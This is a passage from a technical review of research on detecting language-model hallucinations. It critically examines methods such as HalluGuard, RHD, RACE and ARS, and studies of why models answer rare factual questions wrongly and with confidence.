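The term for data-driven errors correlates best with SQuAD, a set of factual questions about Wikipedia passages, and the terms for reasoning-driven errors correlate best with mathematics, as Zeng and colleagues would hope. However, they describe the figures only as correlations with "task families", without specifying what they measured for each family. A related experiment in the appendix suggests that it was detection performance, measured as AUROC. If so, the figures show that each part of the score tracks detection performance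 on a type of benchmark. They don't show that det(K) responds when a particular answer is wrong because the model lacks a fact.

To test that, someone would have to label individual errors by cause and check which term responded. Zeng and colleagues did sort errors by cause on two benchmarks, but they don't explain how or compare those labels with the score. One of the counts is also wrong. They report 1,985 errors on MATH-500, but the 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual errors add up to only 1,965. The 19 may be a misprint for 39, which would give the right total and come close to the reported shares of 98.1% and 1.9%.

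HalluGuard also classifies rival detectors inconsistently by cause. Its introduction lists perplexity as a method for reasoning-driven errors and SelfCheckGPT and FActScore as methods for data-driven errors, but the background section reverses these classifications. Inside is a detector of reasoning-driven errors in the background section and of data-driven errors in the review of related work. The inconsistency is understandable, because perplexity and disagreement are symptoms that either cause can produce. A model may give its answer a low probability because it never learned the fact or because it made a mistake in a calculation.

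An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how hard it is to assign a cause even when the whole answer is visible. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and then buys a toy for $12, which leaves him with $72. The model converts "4 weeks" to "40 days", multiplies 3 by 40 to get 120, subtracts 12 and answers $108. The researchers report that the data-driven signal rises slightly when the model converts the weeks incorrectly, and that the reasoning-driven signal dominates in the later steps.

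Most readers would probably assign the causes the other way round. A model that can do this kind of problem almost certainly knows that a week has seven days, so "40 days" is a slip made while writing the answer. The later steps are correct given that slip: 3 × 40 is 120, and 120 − 12 is 108. If the reasoning-driven signal rises there, it measures how far the answer has moved from the truth, not where the reasoning went wrong. That may still be useful for detection. On a benchmark of errors that build on one another, HalluGuard had an AUROC of 0.980 with Llama 2 70B, and Inside had 0.890.

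### Using the score to guide an answer

Zeng and colleagues also used HalluGuard to improve answers while the model was writing them. They combined it with beam search, which extends several partial answers (ten in this case) and keeps the ones with the best scores. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 72.7% with an ordinary prompt to 81.0%. On Natural, a benchmark of general instructions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 55.2% to 71.0%.

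Much of this gain comes from the search itself. On Natural, every detector tested raised accuracy to at least 65.7%, so at most 5.3 points of HalluGuard's 15.7-point gain can be credited to its advantage over the least effective detector. The comparison on MATH-500 is more favourable to HalluGuard. Perplexity reached 77.1%, and the best rival, a confidence measure called energy, reached 78.0%. Semantic entropy did no better than the ordinary prompt, and P(True) did worse. HalluGuard's 3-point lead over energy amounts to 15 of the 500 problems, which is encouraging but small enough that the experiment is worth repeating with different random samples.

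The paper doesn't describe in enough detail how the researchers scored individual candidates during beam search. The matrix K describes a group of sampled answers, so by itself it gives one score to a question, as semantic entropy does, but beam search needs a separate score for each partial answer. The researchers might have sampled several continuations of every candidate, though that would multiply the computation.

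### Subjects with little documentation

None of these experiments varied how well documented a subject was. In tests of individual components, Zeng and colleagues changed the share of wrong answers by adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings, and in some cases they hid retrieved passages to induce data-driven errors. Hiding a passage forces a model to rely on memory, but it doesn't change how well documented the subject is. The benchmarks surely contain some questions about obscure subjects, and researchers could sort the questions in NQ-Open, for example, by how often each subject appears in a large body of text, without new data.

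The theory includes a term, ε_mismatch, for the mismatch between training and task. This mismatch might well be larger for an obscure subject, which would raise the limit on the data-driven error. But the final score omits the term, so it can reflect missing knowledge only through the ten sampled answers.

If the score mainly measures disagreement, it should, like semantic entropy, catch guesses about obscure subjects but have trouble with falsehoods that the model has learned. When all ten answers are identical, det(K) and κ depend only on the length of the vector that represents the answer, and not on its direction, which might carry the kind of information about truth that a probe uses. A wrong birthplace repeated ten times would therefore get the same values for these two terms as a correct one with a vector of the same length, and only log σ_max could tell them apart.

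## Finding the faulty step in a reasoning trace

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. An ordinary model will usually produce one if the prompt tells it to "think step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to produce one without such a prompt. A trace should make errors easier to find because a detector can examine each step instead of only the answer. But several detectors built for reasoning models still give one score to the whole response, and some older methods work less well when a model reasons first.

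### How errors build up

An answer with several steps can fail in more than one way. The model may make an early mistake and carry it forward, as in the savings problem where four weeks became 40 days. A step may not follow from the ones before it, even when those are all true. Or the trace may be sound but the final answer may not match it.

A mismatch is possible because the answer doesn't always depend on the trace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. Their measure of dependence ranged from under 10% on some tasks to over 60% on others. In some cases the answer seems to have been fixed before the model produced the explanation. Checking the steps would then reveal little about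 where the answer came from.

Longer traces are also more likely to contain an error. If each step had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 20-step trace would have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of being right at every step, and a 100-step trace would have a 13% chance.

The steps in a real reasoning trace aren't independent, because a wrong step tends to make later ones wrong and a hard problem tends to have several hard steps. Suppose 2% of all steps are wrong, but wrong steps come in runs of four. A trace of 20 steps then contains 0.4 wrong steps on average, but about 90% of traces contain none. Reasoning models also go back and correct some of their mistakes, so a trace with a wrong step can still end in the right answer. The reliability of a model's steps is therefore not enough to determine how often its answers are right.

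### Grading every step

The most direct way to find a faulty step is to grade every step. A process reward model is trained to do this, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole response. Developers use both mainly to train reasoning models and to choose among candidate solutions, but a low grade can also serve as a warning. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that Lightman and colleagues found grading each step more reliable than grading the outcome.

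A later version, FG-PRM, uses six process reward models, each trained on one type of error, such as fabrication, factual inconsistency or faulty logic, and combines their grades into one signal. This is a more natural way to separate missing knowledge from bad reasoning than HalluGuard's single formula, because each model learns from examples of its own type of error. The drawback is that six models require more training.

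### The reasoning score

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked inside the model for signs of a faulty step. They started from earlier findings that a model's early layers mostly pass information along, while its later layers do more of the reasoning. If so, the model's prediction should change more in the later layers when a step involves real reasoning than when it only matches a familiar pattern.

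To measure the change, they take a token's hidden state at a later layer and convert it directly into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. They compare these with the probabilities from the final layer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). This is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. The reasoning score of a step c is the average over its tokens t and a chosen set of later layers J:

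R(c) = average over t in c and j in J of JSD(q_final(t), q_j(t))

For example, suppose a later layer would give "28" and "40" a probability of 0.5 each, and the final layer gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.10. It would be 0 if the later layer also gave 0.9 and 0.1. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the researchers chose from the even-numbered layers between 14 and 26.

Sun and colleagues tested the score on arithmetic problems to which GPT-4o had added an irrelevant remark. GPT-4o also judged at which steps the remark had misled the model, and these steps scored significantly lower than the rest. The researchers conclude that the score measures depth of reasoning. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the lower scores came from copying. Such steps will often repeat the remark's words, and copying from the question may need little computation in the later layers, however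 well the model is reasoning.

Three patterns distinguished faulty traces from sound ones:

- Reasoning scores fluctuated more in the first half of the trace.
- In the last quarter, the model's attention (the weights that set how much each earlier token influences the current one) went more often to earlier steps with unusually low or very high scores.
- Steps with high scores usually had low perplexity, meaning that the model found its own text predictable. In faulty traces, some steps had very high scores and high perplexity at once.

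GPT-4o classified many of the steps in the last group as replacing a correct step with a wrong one. Sun and colleagues call this overthinking, and suspect that it comes from training that rewards only the final answer. They trained a small DeepSeek model with an extra reward for moderately high reasoning scores. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.8%, compared with 77.0% without the extra reward, a difference of only nine problems. The gain was larger on one set of graduate-level science questions (41.4% compared with 35.9%).

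### Errors that fool a human reader

Their detector, RHD, is a weighted sum of the average reasoning score and one measure for each pattern. To test it, Sun and colleagues built the ReTruthQA dataset from competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and questions that require facts from several documents. They sampled 20 responses per question from each of two DeepSeek reasoning models.

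To label traces, the researchers counted one as hallucinated only if it had a step after which more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations ended in a wrong answer. They found this faulty step by repeatedly halving the trace. If continuations from the midpoint still succeed, the fault must come later. A trace of 32 steps would need about five cuts, or 80 continuations. Because the method requires the correct answer, it can label training data but can't check a new response.

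GPT-4o mini then removed traces with obviously bad logic. Two annotators read the doubtful cases under a time limit of three to eight minutes, and the researchers kept errors that the annotators missed. The resulting dataset is small, with 2,144 traces covering 57 mathematics questions, 88 science questions and 184 multi-document questions. For the main test, the researchers kept one hallucinated and one truthful trace per question.

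The table gives AUROCs for traces by the model with 7 billion parameters. EigenScore is the measure used in Inside, one of HalluGuard's rivals.

| Detector | Mathematics | Science | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHD | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |
| EigenScore | 0.754 | 0.649 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.751 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| Process reward model | 0.660 | 0.615 | 0.569 |
| Length of the trace | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |

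RHD does well, but GPT-4o and SelfCheckGPT (0.682) both beat it on science using only the text. The process reward model is the better of two that Sun and colleagues tried, both trained on mathematics. Its results are weak partly because GPT-4o mini had removed traces with obviously bad logic from the dataset, and those are the traces a step grader is most likely to catch. On science traces from the larger model, with 14 billion parameters, the process reward model reached 0.727 and RHD reached 0.765.

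The way the weights were chosen may also have raised RHD's scores. The researchers tried all 14,641 combinations of four weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and chose separately for each model, subject and type of test. With so few questions, some combinations will do well by luck, and their two-fold validation offers limited protection against this. The chosen weights also don't fit the theory well. In five of the six tests like those in the table, the average reasoning score had a weight of zero, so overall depth of reasoning contributed nothing. For the 7-billion-parameter model's multi-document questions, only the attention measure had any weight.

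RHD also gives one number to a whole trace. Sun and colleagues didn't test how often an extreme reasoning score marks the step where the trace went wrong, which someone trying to repair the answer would need to know.

### Comparing several traces

A detector can also compare a trace with other attempts at the same question. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of four sampled answers mention New York City, but the traces reach it through different and often false claims. A detector that compared only the answers would find broad agreement. The paper's method, RACE, also compares the reasoning and doesn't need access to the model's hidden states.

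RACE takes one main response and five more samples. A small model trained for this task first condenses each trace to the few steps that lead to its answer, because traces are full of abandoned ideas and repetition. RACE then adds up four scores with equal weight. The table shows how well each score did alone across five reasoning models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts.

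| Score | What raises it | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | Steps in the main trace contradict the other traces | 0.75–0.80 |
| Answer uncertainty | The sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.74–0.78 |
| Answer alignment | The main trace is a poor predictor of the sampled answers | 0.67–0.69 |
| Coherence | The condensed trace omits many of the names and other entities in the full one | 0.51–0.57 |
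| All four | | 0.78–0.81 |

Most of the benefit comes from comparing traces and comparing answers. The coherence score is barely better than guessing, and leaving it out lowered the total by less than 0.005. Condensing the traces matters much more, since comparing the full traces gave an AUROC of only 0.58–0.66. This suggests that much of the disagreement between full traces has little to do with whether the answer is right.

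RACE beat every other method in 23 of 24 combinations of six reasoning models and four question sets. It took about 49% longer than generating a single response, compared with 41% for a method that samples and compares only the answers. The samples run in parallel, so computation increases by more than time does. The consistency score checks each step of the main trace separately, so it could in principle identify the step that other attempts contradict. However, Wang, Su and colleagues tested only whether it predicts a wrong answer. Like semantic entropy, RACE will have trouble detecting an error that the model reaches through the same reasoning every time.

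### Disturbing the model before it answers

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* that adding a trace sometimes made it harder for a probe to detect wrong answers, because the hidden states also reflect the trace's style and wording. Their method, ARS, tests whether the answer is stable once the reasoning is over, instead of judging the steps.

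During training, ARS adds a little random noise to the hidden state of the trace's last token and has the model continue to an answer, six times per question. The same model classifies each new answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the original. ARS then learns a linear transformation of the answers' hidden states that brings agreeing answers closer together and pushes disagreeing ones apart. An ordinary probe takes the transformed states as input. At test time, ARS adds no noise and generates no extra answers, so it requires very little additional computation.

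The timing of the noise matters. Noise in the middle of the trace can change the remaining reasoning unpredictably, and once the answer has begun, its first words largely determine the rest. Paraphrasing the trace didn't work. It gave a probe an AUROC of only 0.49 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.84 for noise at the end of the trace.

On answers by Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, the transformation raised a supervised probe's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 on TruthfulQA and from 0.67 to 0.78 on MATH-500. Each test set was a quarter of its dataset, so the MATH-500 results come from only 125 problems. A transformation learned from school arithmetic also worked well on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for one learned from trivia itself. This is encouraging because probes often fail to transfer between tasks.

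ARS depends on wrong answers being less stable than right ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used stability alone to classify answers to arithmetic problems as right or wrong, and the classifications were correct 80.7% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy on those problems. If the model got 80% of them right, a detector that labelled every answer right would do about as well.

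They also re-tested the two earlier methods, and both did much worse than in their original papers. RHD's AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.62 across two models and four datasets. This is partly understandable, since the re-test used ordinary errors instead of selected persuasive ones, and RHD's weights may not suit new data. RACE's results are harder to explain. On trivia questions with the same DeepSeek model, Wang, Su and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.818, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.499. In the same part of the re-test, eight of the nine rival methods scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including methods with almost nothing in common. This looks more like a problem with the answers or labels than a weakness in every method, so ARS's advantage there is probably smaller than its score of 0.87–0.89 suggests.

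### Whether reasoning hides the signs of error

Unlike the methods above, most detectors weren't designed for reasoning traces. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests how well older detectors perform when a model reasons before answering. Its first experiment uses multiple-choice questions, with the probability of the chosen option as the detector. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with and without a standard chain-of-thought prompt.

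| Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.2% | 95.0% | 0.798 | 0.747 |
| MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.800 | 0.761 |

The model made fewer mistakes, but its token probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. On ARC-Challenge, reasoning eliminated about three-quarters of the errors, and the rest may have been the hardest to detect all along, which could explain some of the drop. But Cheng and colleagues also found that a DeepSeek reasoning model gave its wrong answers much higher probabilities after reasoning, so the prompt does seem to make some errors harder to detect.

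Even so, a user is better off with the reasoning. Only 2.3% of the ARC-Challenge answers given after reasoning were wrong, before any detector ran. If the model answered without reasoning, a detector that caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the right answers would withhold about a quarter of all answers, and 2.6% of those it passed would still be wrong.

Their main experiment covered eight detectors, including perplexity, two versions of SelfCheckGPT, EigenScore and the model's stated certainty. They combined these with four models, four datasets, three styles of chain-of-thought prompt and two ways of marking answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If the prompts had no consistent effect, about half would fall, so the tendency is fairly weak. The count doesn't show how large the drops were.

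For the seven detectors with published counts, the AUROC fell in 66% of combinations when the researchers marked answers by matching their wording, but in only 53% when they compared meanings. Reasoning changes how a model phrases its answers, so matching words may mislabel some of them.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement between samples degrade least and that methods based on self-evaluation degrade most. One of their examples may show why. Asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer but mentioned reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. A few of the other samples still gave the right film, *The Kentuckian*. The overall counts support the conclusion less clearly. The version of SelfCheckGPT that asks a language model to judge agreement got worse in 68 of 96 combinations and EigenScore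 in 48, but a score based on attention, which doesn't compare samples, got worse in only 41.

Reasoning doesn't seem to harm detection more often when the subject is obscure. Detectors got worse in 92 of 168 combinations on PopQA, a dataset with many questions about little-known people and things, compared with 98 of 168 on TriviaQA. The drops could still differ in size.

### Whether reasoning models state more falsehoods

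In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported that its new reasoning models hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the figures on his blog and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
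| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's small size, since small models know less about the world. If both columns are shares of all the questions, o1 answered 63% of them and o3 answered 92%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. These numbers fit OpenAI's explanation, but o3's answers were still less reliable for a user, because 36% of them were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's.

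This comparison can't show that reasoning causes falsehoods, because o1 is a reasoning model too. The survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues, which covers work up to June 2025, cites several studies that did compare reasoning models with ordinary ones. The reasoning models often hallucinated more on simple factual questions, and they were also worse at recognizing questions that have no answer.

Prompting a model to reason may affect its factual accuracy differently from training it to reason. When Cheng and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B to reason, its accuracy on PopQA rose from 30% to 35% when answers were scored by wording, and from 49% to 65% when they were scored by meaning. Writing out some steps seems to help a model recall facts. But a DeepSeek reasoning model built on a Llama model of the same size was less accurate on TriviaQA with reasoning than Llama was without it, scoring 63%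 against 79% by wording and 81% against 86% by meaning. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that training a model to reason can reduce its factual accuracy.

The type of training may affect how often reasoning models hallucinate. The survey cites Yao and colleagues, who found that models did better on factual questions when developers combined training on worked examples with reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and that using either method alone led to severe hallucination. Other researchers cited in the survey attribute hallucination to long traces, because wrong answers tend to come with longer ones. This is weak evidence that length causes errors, since a model is likely to write more when a question is hard. All of these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Developers have had good reason to work on the problem since then, so the figures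 are a poor guide to how often current reasoning models are wrong.

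## Why models answer wrongly and confidently about rare facts

Models make more mistakes about many obscure subjects because training text contains very little about them, and a reasoning trace can't supply a fact that the model never learned. This lack of data doesn't explain why the wrong answers are confident, because a model that lacks a fact could instead spread its probability over many answers or output "I don't know". Much of the confidence seems to come from later stages of training.

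### How often a model has seen a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. They also reported evidence that the link is causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Letting a model retrieve documents reduced the problem.

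Counting documents requires access to the training data, which companies seldom publish. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues instead used a subject's popularity to estimate roughly how often the web discusses it. They built PopQA, now a common test of rare facts, by turning Wikidata facts into questions and recording each subject's popularity, which later work measures by monthly visits to its Wikipedia page.

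A subject's popularity is an imperfect guide to whether a model will answer correctly, because a famous subject can have obscure facts. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B became steadily less accurate as subjects became more obscure, but GPT-4 correctly answered only 46% of questions about even extremely popular subjects.

A more direct test controls what the model reads. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on facts from Google's knowledge graph, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. The models saw each fact once per pass through the data and needed at least 20 passes to get close to their lowest error rate. After even longer training on about 6.5 million facts, the largest model (1.6 billion parameters) was still wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had trained on. Always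 choosing the most likely token reduced this to about 1.5%. Every model was wrong at least half the time on facts the researchers had withheld from training.

The figure of 20 won't apply to commercial models, which are far larger and are trained on facts embedded in ordinary prose. But the experiment shows that a model can easily fail to learn a fact that appears only once in its training data.

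### A lower bound on errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under certain conditions a model must make mistakes about rare facts even if its training text contains none. Their theorem concerns base models, which have only learned to imitate text and haven't yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. With a probability of at least 99%,

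err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, and N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. The theorem has four main conditions:

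- Each question has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, so no pattern can help.
- The training text gives either the right answer or "I don't know", and never a wrong answer.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Users ask each question as often as it comes up in training.

Birthdays come close to meeting these conditions, since a person's name gives almost no clue to the date. Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. The other terms in the bound lower this slightly. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then sr is 0.20, 2/m is 0.005 (there are 364 wrong dates) and the third term is 0.015, so a model with δ = 0 would be wrong at least 18% of the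 time. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90, making the bound useless.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements covered 800,000 well-known people, with 100 statements about each, 96% of the people in the data would appear only once.

The bound uses facts seen once because they help estimate how many facts the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the statements so far concern people who came up only once, about a fifth of future statements will probably concern people who haven't come up at all. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, and it will be right about once in 365 attempts. It could still memorize every birthday it saw once, so the bound doesn't imply that it gets those wrong.

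A model could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but δ would then be large, because the model would give that answer far more often than its training text does. For the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, δ is the difference between their total share of its output and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small in a base model, because otherwise rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, and training should already have made that simple adjustment. They also stress that hallucination isn't inevitable for every system, since a program with a table of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

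Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not include questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version loses its force once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one assumes something about how probable the various facts are.

The theorem does not require the errors to be confident. A well-calibrated model would give each date a probability of about 1/365 for a person it had never encountered, and ten samples would probably produce ten different dates. Semantic entropy should catch such errors easily.

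### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 had been trained further after pretraining, so its developers had a chance to teach it to decline.

The researchers blame these confident errors on the tests that developers try to do well on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", by 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a passable answer with some hallucinations.

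Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain. (For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

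The arithmetic is right, but it shows only what a model would gain by guessing on such tests, not how strongly the tests influence how developers train their models. Developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet their models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, so developers must have considerable room to resist the incentive.

### Questions about things that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured those differences with questions that a model should always decline to answer. They broke real terms and names into pieces and recombined them into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They kept only those with no exact match in Dolma, a public collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They asked either whether the thing exists or, as if it did, what it means or when or where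 it originated. They used a language model to judge whether each response abstained, and counted every response that didn't as a hallucination.

On the full set, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The average over six open models was 16.2% for questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% for questions about its meaning. The table shows some results for a smaller set of invented terms.

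| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

GPT-OSS almost always recognizes an invented term when the question invites doubt, but it usually answers when asked where the term comes from. Some of its errors therefore come from accepting the question's premise rather than from being unable to tell that the term is unfamiliar.

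Larger or more specialized models don't reliably hallucinate less. Llama 3 70B hallucinated more often than the 8B version on seven of eight combinations of question type and kind of name. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B hallucinated about half as often as the general one on medical terms (47% compared with 90%), but medical and legal versions of Mistral 7B did worse than the original in their own fields.

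Jung and Gonen also asked about real names, both rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common (at least 500). They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names correlated more strongly with those for rare names (0.755) than with those for common names (0.322). They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones.

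This is good evidence about how often models answer, but not about how accurate they are. A model that describes a rare disease correctly and one that makes up its symptoms both count as not abstaining. A general tendency to abstain probably explains some of the correlation, since the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common ones.

Some invented terms are also easy to interpret. "Levamisole dermatitis" sounds like a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, and a model that simply says so could be counted as hallucinating. Jung and Gonen found that 17% of the 64 abstentions they inspected still contained false information about something related.

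### How further training raises confidence

PhantomBench measures how often models answer, but not how confident they are. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence of five base models with that of their post-trained versions, which had further training to follow instructions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. An answer's confidence was the geometric mean of its token probabilities, or 1 divided by its perplexity. Each base model gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, while each post-trained version gave 560 to 2,061, 10 to 35 times as many as its base model.

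The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on worked examples | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
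| After reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, but confident right answers also became almost four times as common. For someone who trusts any answer with confidence above 0.95, the risk of error therefore roughly tripled, which is serious but much less than the 13-fold increase suggests.

Huang and colleagues attribute much of this overconfidence to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people preferred. The loss keeps falling as the gap in likelihood between the two answers widens, so it sets no limit on the gap. They argue that this pushes the model towards near certainty even on facts it doesn't know. The argument is incomplete, because the gap can also widen when the rejected answer becomes less likely. Still, confidence rose sharply at this stage in both model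 families they followed.

Chat formatting contributes more to overconfidence than the researchers conclude. They attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the model's parameters, because it persists without the formatting. But removing the formatting cut Llama 3 8B's confident errors from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for the base model. If the two effects simply add up, the parameter changes account for 15% of the increase over the base model for Llama 3 8B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 51% for Mistral 7B.

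The paper's tables also disagree. Qwen3 8B goes from 50 confident errors to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. Post-training lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy in one table and raises it on both sets of questions in another. The direction of the main result is more believable than its size. That direction also fits OpenAI's charts, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

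Confident errors are also hard to detect by resampling. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to these questions, the same false answer came back about 70% of the time. Agreement among the samples barely distinguished confident errors from confident right answers, with an AUROC of 0.52–0.54. Missing knowledge may therefore produce varied guesses more reliably in base models than in the assistants people use.

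### Where the true answer ranks

When a model is almost certain of a wrong answer, the right one might rank second or far lower. Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors from each of two post-trained models and checked where the first token of the true answer ranked among all possible first tokens.

| Model | Questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | Outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
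| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 42 | 21% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19.0% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6.3% |

On TriviaQA, where most subjects are well known, the true answer often ranks just below the model's false one. On PopQA, it usually ranks much lower, so the model's second or third choice would seldom be correct. These ranks may overstate how close the models come to the true answer, because they are based on its first token, which is often a fragment that many names share. But Mistral chooses from 32,768 tokens, so a rank of 42 is still far better than chance. This may mean the model has learned what kind of name fits the question but not which name is correct.

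A simple explanation for confident errors about rare facts is that the models never learned most of these facts, and post-training made them more confident in whatever they produced instead. Huang and colleagues describe the true answer as "suppressed", which suggests that post-training pushed it down. Their figures don't support that, because among confident errors the true answer's first token ranked first about as rarely in the base model (4.1% of cases) as in the post-trained one (3.8%).

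PopQA and TriviaQA differ in more than the popularity of their subjects, because software generated PopQA's questions from a database and quiz enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's. Comparing ranks for popular and unpopular subjects within PopQA would better isolate the effect of popularity.

### Whether larger models' errors are harder to detect

If larger models make fewer mistakes on rare facts, the mistakes that remain might be the hardest to detect. Hron and colleagues tested this with the models they had trained on the knowledge graph. They fine-tuned a copy of each model to detect hallucinations in the original's answers. The detectors' area under the precision–recall curve was lowest for the largest, longest-trained models. They conclude that a more powerful model's hallucinations are harder to detect.

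The conclusion doesn't follow from this measure, because AUPRC tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling wrong answers from right ones. Hron and colleagues wrongly claim in one caption that AUPRC doesn't depend on the proportion of hallucinations, but elsewhere they acknowledge that the imbalance strongly affected their detectors' performance.

Reporting AUROC for the same detectors would help settle the question. For now, the better evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who found that larger models make far fewer varying errors but about as many steady ones. Hron and colleagues also made every fact appear the same number of times, so we can't tell from their detectors' results whether errors about rare facts are harder to catch than errors about common ones.

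### Recent models: wrong answers and abstentions

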